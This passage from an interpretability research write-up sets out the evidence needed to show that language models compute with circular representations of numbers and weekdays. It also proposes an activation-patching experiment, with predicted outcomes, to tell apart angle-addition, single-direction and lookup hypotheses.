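A test for a curve should compare it with a single direction, which may be enough, as it seems to be when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers. For a fair comparison, the direction should be fitted on the same training examples as the curve, and both interventions should leave the same components of the activation unchanged. In Llama, curved steering lost most of its advantage over straight steering once both changed the same components. A plane also has one more dimension than a line, so a good control is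 a second plane spanned by the best single direction and a random one.

If swapping the plane produces the predicted answer, the plane is sufficient to change the output. It may not be necessary, because the network may have another copy of the information. To test this, researchers can keep the plane as it was and swap everything else. If the plane is necessary, the answer should stay the same. They can also remove the plane and check whether this does more damage than removing a random plane of the same size. A lack of damage would be ambiguous, since a backup mechanism may have taken over.

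The network may look up its answers so smoothly that its outputs resemble the result of a calculation, and outputs alone may never distinguish the two. Researchers need to find the weights that receive the coordinates, work out what the next neurons do with them, and compare the total with a formula. This method showed that small networks do modular addition with sines and cosines, and it makes the 28 addition neurons in Llama better evidence than any steering result. Tracing the weights also guards against hidden pathways, since it shows which neurons normally produce the answer.

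Finally, researchers may have fitted the explanation to the results. This is hard to do with a prediction of where the network will fail, provided they write it down before testing. The best example so far is the Pizza algorithm's failure on numbers at opposite points of a circle.

No study of a language model has yet passed all seven tests. The studies of small arithmetic networks come closest, largely because researchers could run every possible input through those networks.

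### A proposed experiment on the weekday circle

The following experiment is a proposal, and the numbers in it are predictions, not results. It is meant to separate three hypotheses about how a model uses the weekday circle when it answers "two days from Monday":

- **The angle.** The model adds the offset to the day's angle, and scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from the result.
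- **One direction.** The model uses only the position along a single direction, and each day has its own value there.
- **Stored points.** The model finds the nearest of seven stored points and looks up the answer for that day.

All three give the right answer for all seven days, so the experiment has to put the activation somewhere else in the plane. The predictions for the second hypothesis depend on the direction, which researchers would have to find first. Suppose it is tilted 10 degrees from Monday's direction towards Tuesday's. The seven days then have these positions along it:

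| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.39 | 0.48 |

The prompt should ask which day is two days after Friday. The researcher then moves the activation to each of the three places in the plane described below and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. No hypothesis predicts the normal answer, Sunday, for any of these placements, so if the model still outputs Sunday, another copy of "Friday" is probably controlling the answer.

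| Where the activation goes | Coordinates | Angle | One direction | Stored points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday | (0.90, 0.43) | Wednesday and Thursday tie | Wednesday | On the border between Wednesday and Thursday |
| Midway along the chord from Monday to Wednesday | (0.39, 0.49) | Thursday, but weaker | Tuesday | Thursday |
| New angle, same projection as Wednesday | (0.12, −0.99) | Monday, with Tuesday close behind | Friday | Monday, by a clear margin |

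The chord cleanly tests the one-direction hypothesis. Its midpoint is 0.62 from the centre at Tuesday's angle, so the angle hypothesis predicts Thursday, two days after Tuesday. Tuesday is also the nearest stored point, at a distance of 0.38, while Monday and Wednesday are both 0.78 away. But the midpoint's position along the single direction is 0.47, almost the same as Sunday's 0.48, so a model that used only that direction would answer Tuesday, two days after Sunday.

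Some chords are less useful than others. For example, the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday is at −0.03 along the direction, close to Wednesday's −0.05, so all three hypotheses would predict the same answer. The researcher therefore has to choose the chords after finding the direction and before running the test.

The last placement tests the one-direction hypothesis again, this time with a point on the circle. The point, at 277 degrees, is 20 degrees past Saturday but has the same position along the direction as Wednesday, so a model that used only that position would answer Friday. The other two hypotheses both predict Monday, but by different margins. Under the angle hypothesis, Monday scores 1 and Tuesday 0.62 for an ordinary Saturday, a lead of 0.38. At the new point, the scores are 0.94 and 0.85, a lead of only 0.09. A model that looked up the nearest day would treat the point as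 Saturday and keep the full lead.

The arc separates the same two hypotheses, but its midpoint is the least informative place to test because both predict a tie or near-tie there. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, the angle hypothesis predicts that Wednesday's lead over Thursday has already fallen by half, from 0.38 to 0.19. The lookup hypothesis predicts that the lead has hardly changed and that the answer switches abruptly near the middle. The researcher should therefore measure the whole path in small steps, preferably just after the operation, since later layers might sharpen a gradual change into an abrupt one. If the lead falls gradually, a smooth lookup remains possible, and the researcher would have to trace the weights to rule it out.

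Another intervention tests whether the model needs the second coordinate. The researcher flattens the circle onto the single direction by keeping each day's position along it and setting the other coordinate to zero. If the model uses only that direction, its answers should not change. If it uses the angle, the seven days collapse into two, because Monday, Tuesday and Sunday all end up at 10 degrees, closest to Monday, and the other four end up at 190 degrees, closest to Friday. The model should then answer every question as if it were about Monday or Friday. The stored-points hypothesis predicts the same collapse.

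Before trying this experiment on a language model, researchers should run it on small networks whose method they already know: one that adds angles, one built to use a single direction, and one built as a lookup. If the experiment cannot identify these correctly, its result on a language model would be weak evidence. They should also repeat it with different offsets and wordings, and record whether the new activations switch on neurons that ordinary prompts leave inactive. The chord's midpoint is especially suspect because it lies inside the circle. If the model responds to it with words that are not days, that result supports none of the hypotheses.

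The choice of layer and token matters as much as the choice of points. Llama-3.1-8B does not add at the token where it represents weekdays on a circle, so the experiment would test only how the model converts a position on the circle into whatever it adds, which is probably a number. A lookup would be enough for that conversion. Mistral 7B may be a better candidate, because its answers depend on the angle in the plane and nobody has yet shown how it adds.
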